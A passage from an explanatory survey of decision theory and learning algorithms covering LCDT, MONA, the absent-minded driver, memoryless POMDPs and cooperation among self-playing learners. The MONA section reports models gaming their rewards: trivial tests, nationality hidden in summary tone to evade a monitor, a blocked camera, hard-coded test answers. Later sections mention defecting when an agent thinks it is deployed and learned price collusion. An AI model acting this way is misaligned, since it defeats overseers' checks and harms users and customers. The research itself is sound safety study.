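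LCDT works poorly when a human overseer rates the agent's answers. The agent assumes that its answer cannot influence the rating, so it is indifferent between all answers. According to the post, such an agent could not even ask someone to open a door. It does respond to approval that a formula computes without a human in between. The post therefore recommends LCDT mainly for systems that simulate a person or a group of people.

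The protection also depends on the agent's model labelling the right things as agents. If the model represents a human as a mechanism that makes no decisions, LCDT does not stop the agent from deceiving that human. LCDT also does not make an agent short-sighted about the rest of the world. In Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the current move affects the next reward without passing through anyone's decision, so an LCDT agent that cared about its next reward would cooperate. The post gives no procedure for training such an agent, and its test problems are thought experiments.

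### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train language models by combining a short horizon with an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus all later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. The overseer must not base its approval on what happened afterwards.

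MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of these tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It received a higher measured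 reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on good tests it had never seen. The results held across ten runs per method. The prompt told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and the researchers think this affected what it learned.

In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model soon stopped triggering the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, its performance collapsed. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more negative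 tone for some nationalities. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. The MONA agent left the camera unblocked and pushed in a single box, as intended. When the approval scores were very noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

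Farquhar and colleagues also tested a later reward in the loan task, replacing the overseer's judgement of the rewritten text with a result. A frozen copy of a model read the text and made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the rewriting step. The training was as myopic as before, but the model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, because the frozen model responded to it. An overseer who consults a better forecaster could cause the same problem without running the frozen model. For instance, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward.

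A short horizon and scoring an act before seeing its outcome are therefore separate safeguards. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can choose and collect the money in a single step. If the money is its immediate reward, a one-step horizon does not exclude the outcome from the reward, and by Oesterheld's theorem the agent's own decision theory still determines its choice. The overseer's theory determines the choice only if the whole reward for the step is a judgement of the act. MONA could also stop working if developers trained many models this way and kept the one with the best final results, since that selection would resemble Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. The MONA experiments did not test this.

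Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems. It gives up good strategies that the overseer would not recognise, and they doubt that it could have produced "Move 37", the move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. It also does not prevent one-step hacks, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and prints the expected answers.

### Which parts of language-model training score results

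In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person, or a reward model trained on people's judgements, scores a response without waiting to find out whether its advice worked. Graders that compare a response with written criteria, or check each step of an argument, also score it without waiting for an outcome. The score does depend on a result when a program has to pass tests or an agent has to complete a task on a computer. Checking a mathematical answer against a known solution falls in between, because the answer has no consequences in the world, but the solution gives the grader information that the answer alone may not contain.

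A single training run can include both kinds of reward, as in the coding experiment, where one model read the tests and a computer then ran the code. Developers can also turn one kind into the other. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal to show raters the simulated consequences of a response before they rate it, so that training is less likely to reward models for flattering users. Farquhar and colleagues prefer raters who judge in advance, because feedback based on consequences can reward plans that the rater does not understand.

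When a chatbot says it would take both boxes, its rater scores a stated opinion, not winnings, so the rater's own view of Newcomb's problem determines the score. If developers rewarded a model with its actual winnings against a predictor, what it learned would depend instead on the training algorithm and on what the predictor tracks.

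## Agents without memory: the absent-minded driver

In most of the environments so far, a predictor or some other outside party made the reward depend on the policy. The same dependence arises when an agent cannot tell two situations apart. The agent must use the same action probabilities in both, so the reward for an action in one depends on how the agent acts in the other. The standard example is a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit.

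### The driver's problem

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his late-night drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

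He cannot plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because his plan can contain only one instruction for what to do at an exit. Always turning off earns 0 and always driving on earns 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, with a fresh random draw each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected reward is

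4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = ⅔, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25.

Randomising helps because the driver can face two identical-looking choices on one trip, a situation Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. Following a 1957 result by John Isbell, they prove that without absentmindedness some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

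### The temptation to change plan

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and has sensibly planned to drive on. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off has an expected value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while his plan earns 1. He wants to change his mind, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew that he would come to an exit.

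The problem remains if he can randomise. With p = ⅔, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 60% of his visits to an exit are to the first one. If he could choose a new probability q of driving on from now on, he would expect

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q).

This is highest at q = ⅓, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to ⅔. But a driver who always drove on with probability ⅓ would average only 1 per trip. Under this reasoning, the only policy he would not want to change is driving on with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19.

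In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what to do there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as given. Turning off is then worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 8/5, and driving on is worth 0.6 × (⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 8/5. Because the two values are equal, he has no reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar.

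Piccione and Rubinstein, in their reply *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), accept this as one plausible way to model the driver, but not the only one. They ask why he should treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The disagreement resembles the one between CDT and EDT, since Aumann and colleagues hold fixed whatever the present act cannot cause, as CDT does.

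The reply also discusses a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa, who replaces the driver with two agents, one at each exit and each equally likely to be at the first. If both must behave alike, the solution is again to drive on with probability ⅔. But it is also stable for one agent always to turn off and the other always to drive on. This earns 2 on average, because the driver gets home whenever the agent that drives on comes first. A single memoryless policy cannot reproduce this, though two programs with separate parameters could.

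### Which average a learner keeps

A learner can face this problem without any view about which exit it is at. Suppose it makes many trips and, for each choice at an exit, records the total reward of that trip. A trip includes on average 1 visit to the first exit and p visits to the second. Turning off earns 0 at the first and 4 at the second. Driving on earns 4 − 3p on average at the first and 1 at the second. The learner's averages therefore approach

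turning off: 4p/(1 + p)

driving on: (4 − 3p + p)/(1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p)

| Probability of driving on, p | Average after turning off | Average after driving on | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| ⅓ | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| ⅔ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Driving on has the higher average when p is below ⅔, and turning off has the higher average when p is above it. The optimal policy is therefore a resting point for the learner, and the only one. (The values at p = 0 and p = 1 for the action not taken are what an occasional exploratory choice would earn.)

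A learner still has to be able to mix the two actions. An ε-greedy learner always favours one of them. When it favours driving on, its exploratory exits earn 2 on average, so its estimate for turning off rises until it switches. Turning off then earns 0, the estimate falls, and the learner switches back. It ends up driving on in nearly every trip and earns about 1. A softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly enough could keep mixing them, as in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus.

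At the optimum, both averages are 1.6, although a trip earns 1.33 on average. Trips that go past the first exit earn more than trips that end there, and they count twice because they contain two choices. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) notes that probabilities can change under absentmindedness even when no new information arrives. For the learner, this change comes from averaging over visits instead of trips.

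The learner does worse if it stops counting two-choice trips twice. Suppose each trip has a total weight of 1, split equally between the choices made on it. At p = ⅔, the average for turning off falls to 1, because bad trips that end at the first exit now have twice the weight of trips that end at home. The average for driving on stays at 1.6, so the learner drives on more often until the averages meet at p ≈ 0.87, where it earns about 1.21. Piccione and Rubinstein point out a similar problem for a driver who forms his beliefs by dividing each trip's probability among its exits. At the optimum, he would value turning off at 4/3 and driving on at 5/3.

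A learner can also attach values to whole policies. If it tries each candidate p for many trips and averages over trips, it estimates 4p − 3p² and picks ⅔. If it instead records a trip's reward once for every exit reached and averages over those records, it estimates (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53. This second formula comes from a reader's comment on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver*. The commenter explains that it double counts trips that reach both exits, because they involve two instances of the decision but yield only one reward.

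| The learner values | It counts | Probability of driving on | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| each action | every visit | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| each action | every trip once | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| the whole policy | every trip once | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| the whole policy | every visit | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Raising p changes what happens at both exits, so a comparison of action values has to include both, weighted by how often the driver reaches each. The value of the whole policy already includes both exits.

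### Policy gradients over repeated visits

The policy gradient adds up the effect of a change in p over all visits. At the first exit, which every trip reaches, driving on is better than turning off by 4 − 3p. At the second exit, which a fraction p of trips reach, it is worse by 3. The sum is

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p,

which is the slope of the expected reward. REINFORCE therefore learns the optimal policy here, although it learns to two-box against a policy predictor. In Newcomb's problem, training code has to record the predictor's call of the policy as well as the agent's own. Both of the driver's choices are moves in the environment, so ordinary code credits both.

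This depends on crediting both choices in each trip. At p = 0.5, half of all trips end at the first exit and contribute nothing because the reward is 0. A quarter end at the second exit with a reward of 4, but they also contribute nothing because the scores of +0.5 for driving on and −0.5 for turning off cancel. The remaining quarter reach the motel, with a reward of 1 and a total score of 1, so the average update is +0.25. If the code credited only the first choice, the average update would be +0.625 and would stay positive for every p below 1, so the learner would end up always driving on, with a reward of 1 per trip.

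### When optimal policies are also causal ones

Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this result for memoryless environments, in which the agent's choice can depend only on its current observation. In these environments, a CDT agent could follow any optimal policy, provided it weights each place it might be in by how often it is there. Cooper and colleagues' Generalised Thirding uses the same weights. Taylor's setting includes Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent.

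Let N(s) be the expected number of visits to situation s, and q(s, a) the expected reward after taking action a there and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the agent moves a small probability ε from action a to action b whenever it sees a certain observation. To a first approximation, its expected reward changes by

ε × Σ N(s) [q(s, b) − q(s, a)],

summed over all situations that produce this observation. Dividing the sum by the total number of visits gives the advantage of b over a for an agent that thinks it is in s with probability proportional to N(s). If the agent sometimes takes a, and b has a positive advantage, the shift would raise its expected reward, so the policy was not optimal. An optimal policy therefore never uses an action that such an agent would consider inferior. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved the corresponding result for a single decision maker with imperfect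 recall.

The converse fails because the condition only rules out small improvements. Suppose the driver's rewards are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for neither. Always driving on earns 2. But a driver who always turns off knows he is at the first exit. If he drove on just once, he would turn off at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1, so always turning off is also a causal policy. If he drives on with probability p, his expected reward is 1 − p + 2p². Its slope, 4p − 1, is negative below p = ¼, so a policy gradient learner that starts there ends up always turning off and earns 1 instead of 2.

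An agent can get stuck in this way without absentmindedness. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses again. Choosing right both times is best, but choosing left both times is also stable, because changing only one of the choices doesn't help. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends the idea of treating one's other choices as given to games with several players. It shows that every finite game has at least one stable solution of this kind, though that solution may not be a good one.

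The theorem also assumes that if the agent could mistake one situation for another, it could also mistake the second for the first. A driver who recognises the first exit, but at the second is unsure which one he has reached, would violate this assumption. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* drops the assumption and constructs a case in which following the best plan is no longer the best action at the moment of choice. It also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

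### Learning when the state is hidden

Machine learning researchers study these problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, but the agent sees only an observation that several states can share. An agent can deal with this by remembering past observations and estimating the hidden state. That often takes a lot of computation, which a memoryless policy avoids.

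Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much a memoryless agent can lose when two states look identical. In each state of their example, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives −R and leaves it in place. The rewarded action differs between the states. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that saw the state could earn a discounted total of 10. The best deterministic memoryless policy is rewarded at most once and then loses 1 on every step, for a total of −8. Choosing at random earns 0 on average. Alternating the two actions earns at least 8, but requires the agent to remember its last action.

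They also proved what common algorithms learn in such environments. In an ordinary Markov decision process, Q-learning reaches the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. In a POMDP, the values it learns depend on the exploration policy, because that policy affects how likely each hidden state is given an observation.

One-step methods also miss differences that the next observation hides, because they credit an action with its immediate reward plus the estimated value of that observation. In another of the paper's examples, two starting points lead to states that look the same, but only one starting point reliably leads to a reward of 2. One-step learning gives both starting points the same value.

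Suppose the driver learns by Q-learning without discounting. After he passes the first exit, the algorithm updates its estimate for driving on towards its higher current estimate of the two actions. After he passes the second, it updates that estimate towards the motel's reward of 1. While driving on has the higher estimate, that estimate is an average of itself and 1, so it must settle at 1. Turning off earns an average of 4p/(1 + p), where p is the probability of driving on, and this exceeds 1 when p is above ⅓. The learner therefore favours driving on when p is below ⅓ and turning off when p is above it, so it can settle only at p = ⅓, which earns 1 per trip. A learner that updates from the trip's actual reward settles at p = ⅔ and earns 1.33 per trip.

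Methods that rely less on one-step estimates do better in practice. One of them, Sarsa(λ), extends SARSA by passing credit back over several earlier steps, with λ setting how far. According to *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, experiments had shown that Sarsa(λ) can efficiently find the best deterministic memoryless policy in several POMDPs. The driver's best policy is random, however. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1994) developed an algorithm that also searches random policies, and found it computationally tractable.

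Policy gradient methods handle random policies naturally. GPOMDP, the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, estimates the gradient from a single long run without access to the hidden state and stores only two numbers per policy parameter. A setting β between 0 and 1 controls how far back the algorithm credits actions for a reward. As β approaches 1, the estimate approaches the true gradient. The paper proves that the algorithm converges.

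Policy gradient learning can settle on a poor policy even when it follows the true gradient, and experiments suggest that this is common. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares policy gradient learning from random starting points in POMDPs and in matched environments where the agent sees the full state. It covers 18 problem sizes, with 4 to 12 states, 2 to 4 actions, and 2 or 3 observations. When the state was hidden, 10% to 37% of runs ended at a worse policy than the best one found, compared with 0% to 5% when it was visible. These problems are small and artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but the gap appeared at every size tested.

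### The cost of finding the best memoryless policy

Finding the best policy in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the policy may use memory. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than any in NP, and no known algorithm solves them efficiently in general. There are fewer memoryless policies to search, but Michael Littman showed that finding the best one is still NP-hard, as *Learning Policies with External Memory* recounts.

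Game theorists reached a similar result for players who forget. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) explains that solving such games is NP-hard even with a single player, whereas games with perfect recall can be solved in polynomial time. It also identifies a new class of forgetful players whose games can still be solved in polynomial time, provided the players are not absent-minded.

The difficulty comes from having to coordinate choices that the agent cannot connect through memory, and it arises even in short, simple problems. A proof in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), by Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Goldberg, turns a cooperative game for two players into a problem for one forgetful agent, who chooses first for one player and then for the other. Chance moves once, the agent moves twice with at most three actions each time, and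 the agent is not absent-minded.

For this reason, practical methods often look for a policy that no small change would improve, like the one the driver's learner reaches. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares algorithms for finding such policies on 61 problems. Regret matching, which gives an action more probability the more the agent would have gained by taking it in the past, consistently beat standard methods such as projected gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. It also has no step size to tune. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) introduces a method that improves deterministic policies in rounds without gradients, and reports that gradient methods are much less efficient on the problems it targets.

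Some of the 61 problems concern AI safety tests in which an agent cannot tell that it is in a simulation. The training-and-deployment problem from the LCDT post has the same structure as the absent-minded driver problem, with defecting in place of turning off. A learner that credits each choice with the total reward of its run would therefore settle on the best policy, which defects with probability 5/8.

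## Learners that play against copies of themselves

The absent-minded driver uses one policy at both exits because he cannot tell them apart. Two players in a game can also share a policy, such as when both run the same trained program. Unlike the driver, who gets one reward for both choices, each player gets its own reward. A learner's final behavior depends on which rewards the training code credits to which moves.

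Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Both players use a policy that cooperates with probability p, and each makes its own random draw. Each player then expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

If both copies cooperate with probability p, each copy's expected payoff rises with p, from 1 to 3, so the optimal policy is to always cooperate. A player that treats the copy's behaviour as fixed expects 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting therefore always looks better, by 1 + p, and if both copies reason this way, each gets 1.

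The copy acts as a policy predictor, so the full gradient is the score-function part plus a response term. The score-function part is −(1 + p). The response term is the rate at which the player's reward rises with p in the copy's policy, which is 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p. The two parts sum to 3 − 2p, the slope of the expected reward.

### Which training set-ups learn to cooperate

Sharing parameters does not by itself make a learner cooperate. If one policy plays both sides and the training code runs REINFORCE on each player's move using that player's own reward, both updates push towards defection, because neither includes the effect of a player's move on the other player's reward. Crediting every move with the sum of the two rewards includes that effect. The sum is 6 for two cooperators, 5 for a cooperator and a defector, and 2 for two defectors. If the policy cooperates with probability p,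 cooperating beats defecting by 6p + 5(1 − p) − 5p − 2(1 − p) = 3 − 2p, which is the full slope of each player's expected reward with respect to p. For the same reason, Meyer and colleagues' robots repaired the leaks when they received the sum of both rewards.

In ordinary self-play, a learner plays against a fixed copy of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which one agent's policy stays fixed while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. This suits games with a winner and a loser, such as Go, but in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a fixed copy is to defect.

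Independent learners have separate parameters. Claus and Boutilier, in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguish learners that ignore the other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions and the other agents' strategies. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses REINFORCE learners that ignore the other agents. Each learner updates its own parameters using its own return, and the other learner affects this update only through the rewards. Without memory or a choice of partner, each learner therefore moves towards defection.

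| Training set-up | Reward credited to a move | Gain from cooperating | Each player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for both players, joint credit | both players' rewards | 3 − 2p | 3 |
| One policy for both players, separate credit | the mover's own | −(1 + p) | 1 |
| Self-play against a frozen copy | the learner's own | −(1 + p) | 1 |
| Two independent policy gradient learners | each learner's own | −(1 + p) | 1 |

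(In the last two rows, p is the other player's probability of cooperating.)

These results assume that the two copies draw their random numbers separately. If they share a random seed, cooperating yields a reward of 3 and defecting yields 1, so even a learner with separate credit will cooperate, just as it would one-box against a predictor that has its seed.

### Teams with a common reward

Crediting every move with the sum of the rewards turns the dilemma into a common-payoff game, in which all players get the same reward. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about such games in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. If interchangeable players all use the same policy, and no small change to this shared policy would raise the reward, then the policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single player could raise the reward by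 switching to any other policy.

The proof resembles Taylor's argument for memoryless agents. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action. If all n players shift a small probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one player's move changes is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more change is proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the gain from single changes outweighs any loss from several players changing together. A small step would therefore improve the shared policy, which contradicts the assumption.

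This argument fails for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma because the players' rewards differ. If both copies always cooperate and each then shifts a probability ε to defection, each player gains 2ε from its own defections and loses 3ε from the copy's, so each is worse off by ε. Always cooperating is therefore the best shared policy, yet either player would gain 2 by defecting alone. Emmons and colleagues remark that the dilemma cannot be turned into a common-payoff game without losing its essential structure.

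The theorem does not guarantee a good policy. In one example, two self-driving taxis each choose between taking people home and taking people to work. They get 2 if they choose different trips and 1 if they choose the same trip. If each independently chooses the work trip with probability p, they expect 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when p = ½. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because both of its choices earn 1.5 when the other taxi chooses each trip half the time. They could earn 2 if one always went to work and the other always went home, but a shared policy cannot do this without a signal to tell the taxis apart.

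Such a policy is also fragile. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to go to work, the other does better by always going home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside a class of degenerate games, the best shared policy withstands small joint changes like this exactly when it is deterministic. They then searched for the best shared policies in randomly generated games with 2 to 5 players and 2 to 5 actions. In games with payoffs drawn uniformly at random, 36% to 60% of the best policies they found were mixed, and therefore unstable. In games that reward everyone for choosing the same action, the best policy was always deterministic.

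The theorem implies that once a team with shared parameters has reached such an optimum, a developer cannot raise the common reward by retraining one member while freezing the others. The proof requires policies that can move a little probability onto any single action, so it does not cover policies that draw their actions from a bell curve.

### Q-learners that cooperate without memory

Always defecting is the only ratifiable policy in the prisoner's dilemma, so a value-based learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on any other policy, but it may not settle at all. Two independent Q-learners often cooperate for long stretches even when they have no memory of earlier rounds.

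Banchio and Mantegazza explain how learners can come to cooperate in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). In their game, Alice and Bob each have two dollars and decide whether to invest them in a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and split equally. Investing is cooperation, and for every g in that range each player does better by keeping the money. In simulations with a large g, the learners still cooperated, but imperfectly, switching at random between cooperating and defecting. They cooperated because their estimates were coupled.

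For example, suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both learners have a learning rate of 0.1 and count only the immediate reward. They have been cooperating, so both estimate the value of cooperation at 3. Alice estimates the value of defection at 2.9 and Bob at 2.5. Alice then defects while exploring and gets 5, which raises her estimate for defection to 3.11. Bob gets 0, which lowers his estimate for cooperation to 2.7. Alice keeps defecting and Bob soon defects too, but mutual defection gives each learner only 1, so their estimates for defection fall quickly. After five more rounds, both estimates for defection are below those for cooperation, and both learners cooperate again.

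Cooperation recovers because a learner updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both learners defect, their estimates for cooperation stay high. If they also updated the estimate for the action they didn't take, each update would favor defection, by 2 when the other player cooperated and by 1 when it defected. Banchio and Mantegazza find that the coupling disappears when learners update all their actions at the same rate.

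Researchers disagree about how such learners end up. According to Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a wide class of value-based algorithms always converges to one of two states, and a formula containing the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether the players learn to cooperate or defect. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), players may be trapped in mutual defection for some time, because each occasional try at cooperating confirms that defection is better, but they can still get out.

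The correlation is strongest when both players run the same deterministic algorithm. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that two such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma always end up cooperating, whatever the payoffs. Once their histories match, they make the same move in every round, so they only compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. They act like copies that share a seed, except that they use no random numbers. The paper extends the result, under a condition on the settings, to a popular algorithm that adds a bonus to its estimates for rarely tried actions.

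Neither player punishes the other in these cases, so nothing protects their cooperation from a player who behaves differently. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) lets the players choose how much their algorithms explore. If only one algorithm explores, it learns to exploit the other's naive cooperation, and both eventually learn the least cooperative action.

### Cooperation through memory and punishment

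A player that remembers the last round can base its move on what the other player did. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Defecting once against it and then returning to cooperation yields 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, so with the payoffs used here cooperation is best once the discount factor exceeds ⅔. Because tit-for-tat reacts to past acts, a learner that remembers the last round faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and a CDT agent would cooperate here too.

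Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained several kinds of Q-learner in the repeated game. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. They had more difficulty against another Q-learner, because each was adapting to a changing opponent and neither started with a policy designed to encourage cooperation. Learners that saw more of the history, kept their values in a table and explored for longer did best.

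Economists study the same problem in pricing, where cooperation between sellers means high prices at the customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous round. The programs did not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. On average they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made over competitive pricing, depending on the learning and exploration rates.

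High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn to undercut each other, so Calvano and colleagues compared each program's final strategy with the best possible reply to its rival. At one representative setting, both programs were playing a best reply in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. When a program cut its price, its rival punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

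The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Programs without memory made only modest extra profits, slightly more than the coarse price grid alone would produce. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the extra profit from over 80% to 16%, of which the grid could account for about 12 percentage points. Unlike Banchio and Mantegazza's programs, these cooperated mainly because they could punish. The difference may come from the games, since two sellers with 15 prices have more ways to miscoordinate than two players with two moves. The evidence is of limited practical relevance because the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle at the middle of the range of settings.

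Later work is less sure that the two kinds of cooperation are easy to separate. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) reviews research that questions the economic interpretation Calvano and colleagues gave to punishment. A proof by Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how the two can combine. One Q-table plays both sides of the repeated game, and each player sees both moves from the previous round. Three policies are then consistent with their own value estimates:

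- always defecting;
- grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation;
- Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

Their experiments use the pool game with g = 1.8. Mutual cooperation pays 3.6, mutual defection 2, and a lone defector gets 3.8 against the cooperator's 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6. Suppose the learner starts by always defecting and never explores. The two copies share a table, so they always make the same move and only ever see mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The learner then changes its policy twice:

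1. Both players defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. If the estimate for cooperating there starts above 5, the players eventually switch to cooperating after mutual defection.
2. They now alternate between the two outcomes, because they still defect after mutual cooperation. Alternating is worth 6.5 to a player about to defect. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation starts above 6.5, the estimate for defecting drops below it, and the players switch to Pavlov.

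After that, they cooperate in every round, and the estimate for cooperating rises towards 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9. To reach Pavlov, the learner's initial estimate for cooperating must be between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. When the initial estimates were outside these ranges, the learner did not reach Pavlov.

The copies learn to cooperate because their moves match, and they keep cooperating because defecting no longer benefits them. A player who defects against Pavlov gets 3.8, and then both defect for a round. This mild punishment deters defection only if the discount factor exceeds the gain from defecting divided by the loss from a round of mutual defection, which is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 here. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the ratio is 2/2 = 1, so the punishment is too weak at any discount factor below 1. Grim trigger would still sustain cooperation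 in that game if the discount factor exceeded ½, but the proof does not show that the learner finds it.

Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to show that learners that explore a little cooperate with high probability if the learning rate is also small. They ran each setting 100 times, and no run with an exploration rate of 0.2 reached cooperation. A neural network that trained first against a random player and then against itself also moved from always defecting to Pavlov. Bertrand and colleagues say the main limitation of their proof is the shared table. In simulations by other researchers, learners with separate tables switched between strategies but cooperated most of the time.

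Agents that share a network can also fail to cooperate. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many agents use a single deep Q-network to play a changing prisoner's dilemma, and exploration undermines their cooperation. Redesigning what each agent observes reduces the problem.

Agents can also train against varied partners instead of copies of themselves. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains sequence models, which take the history of play as input, against a mixed pool of partners. The agents learn to infer what kind of player a partner is from its moves, and to adapt during the game. Adapting in this way makes them open to extortion, in which a player makes cooperation on unequal terms the partner's best reply. When all the agents can extort each other, the pressure leads them to cooperate.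 Unlike earlier approaches, the method needs no assumptions about how opponents learn.

### Players that can see how alike they are

Players cannot punish defection in a game played only once. Earlier work showed that programs can still cooperate if they can read each other's source code, for example by cooperating only with exact copies. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) examines whether less information is enough. In its model, each player sees only a possibly noisy number that measures how different the two policies are.

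A simple example uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player 1 point more than cooperating. The other player's cooperation always adds 3 points to the player's payoff. Each player's policy is a threshold. The player sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if this total is no greater than its own threshold.

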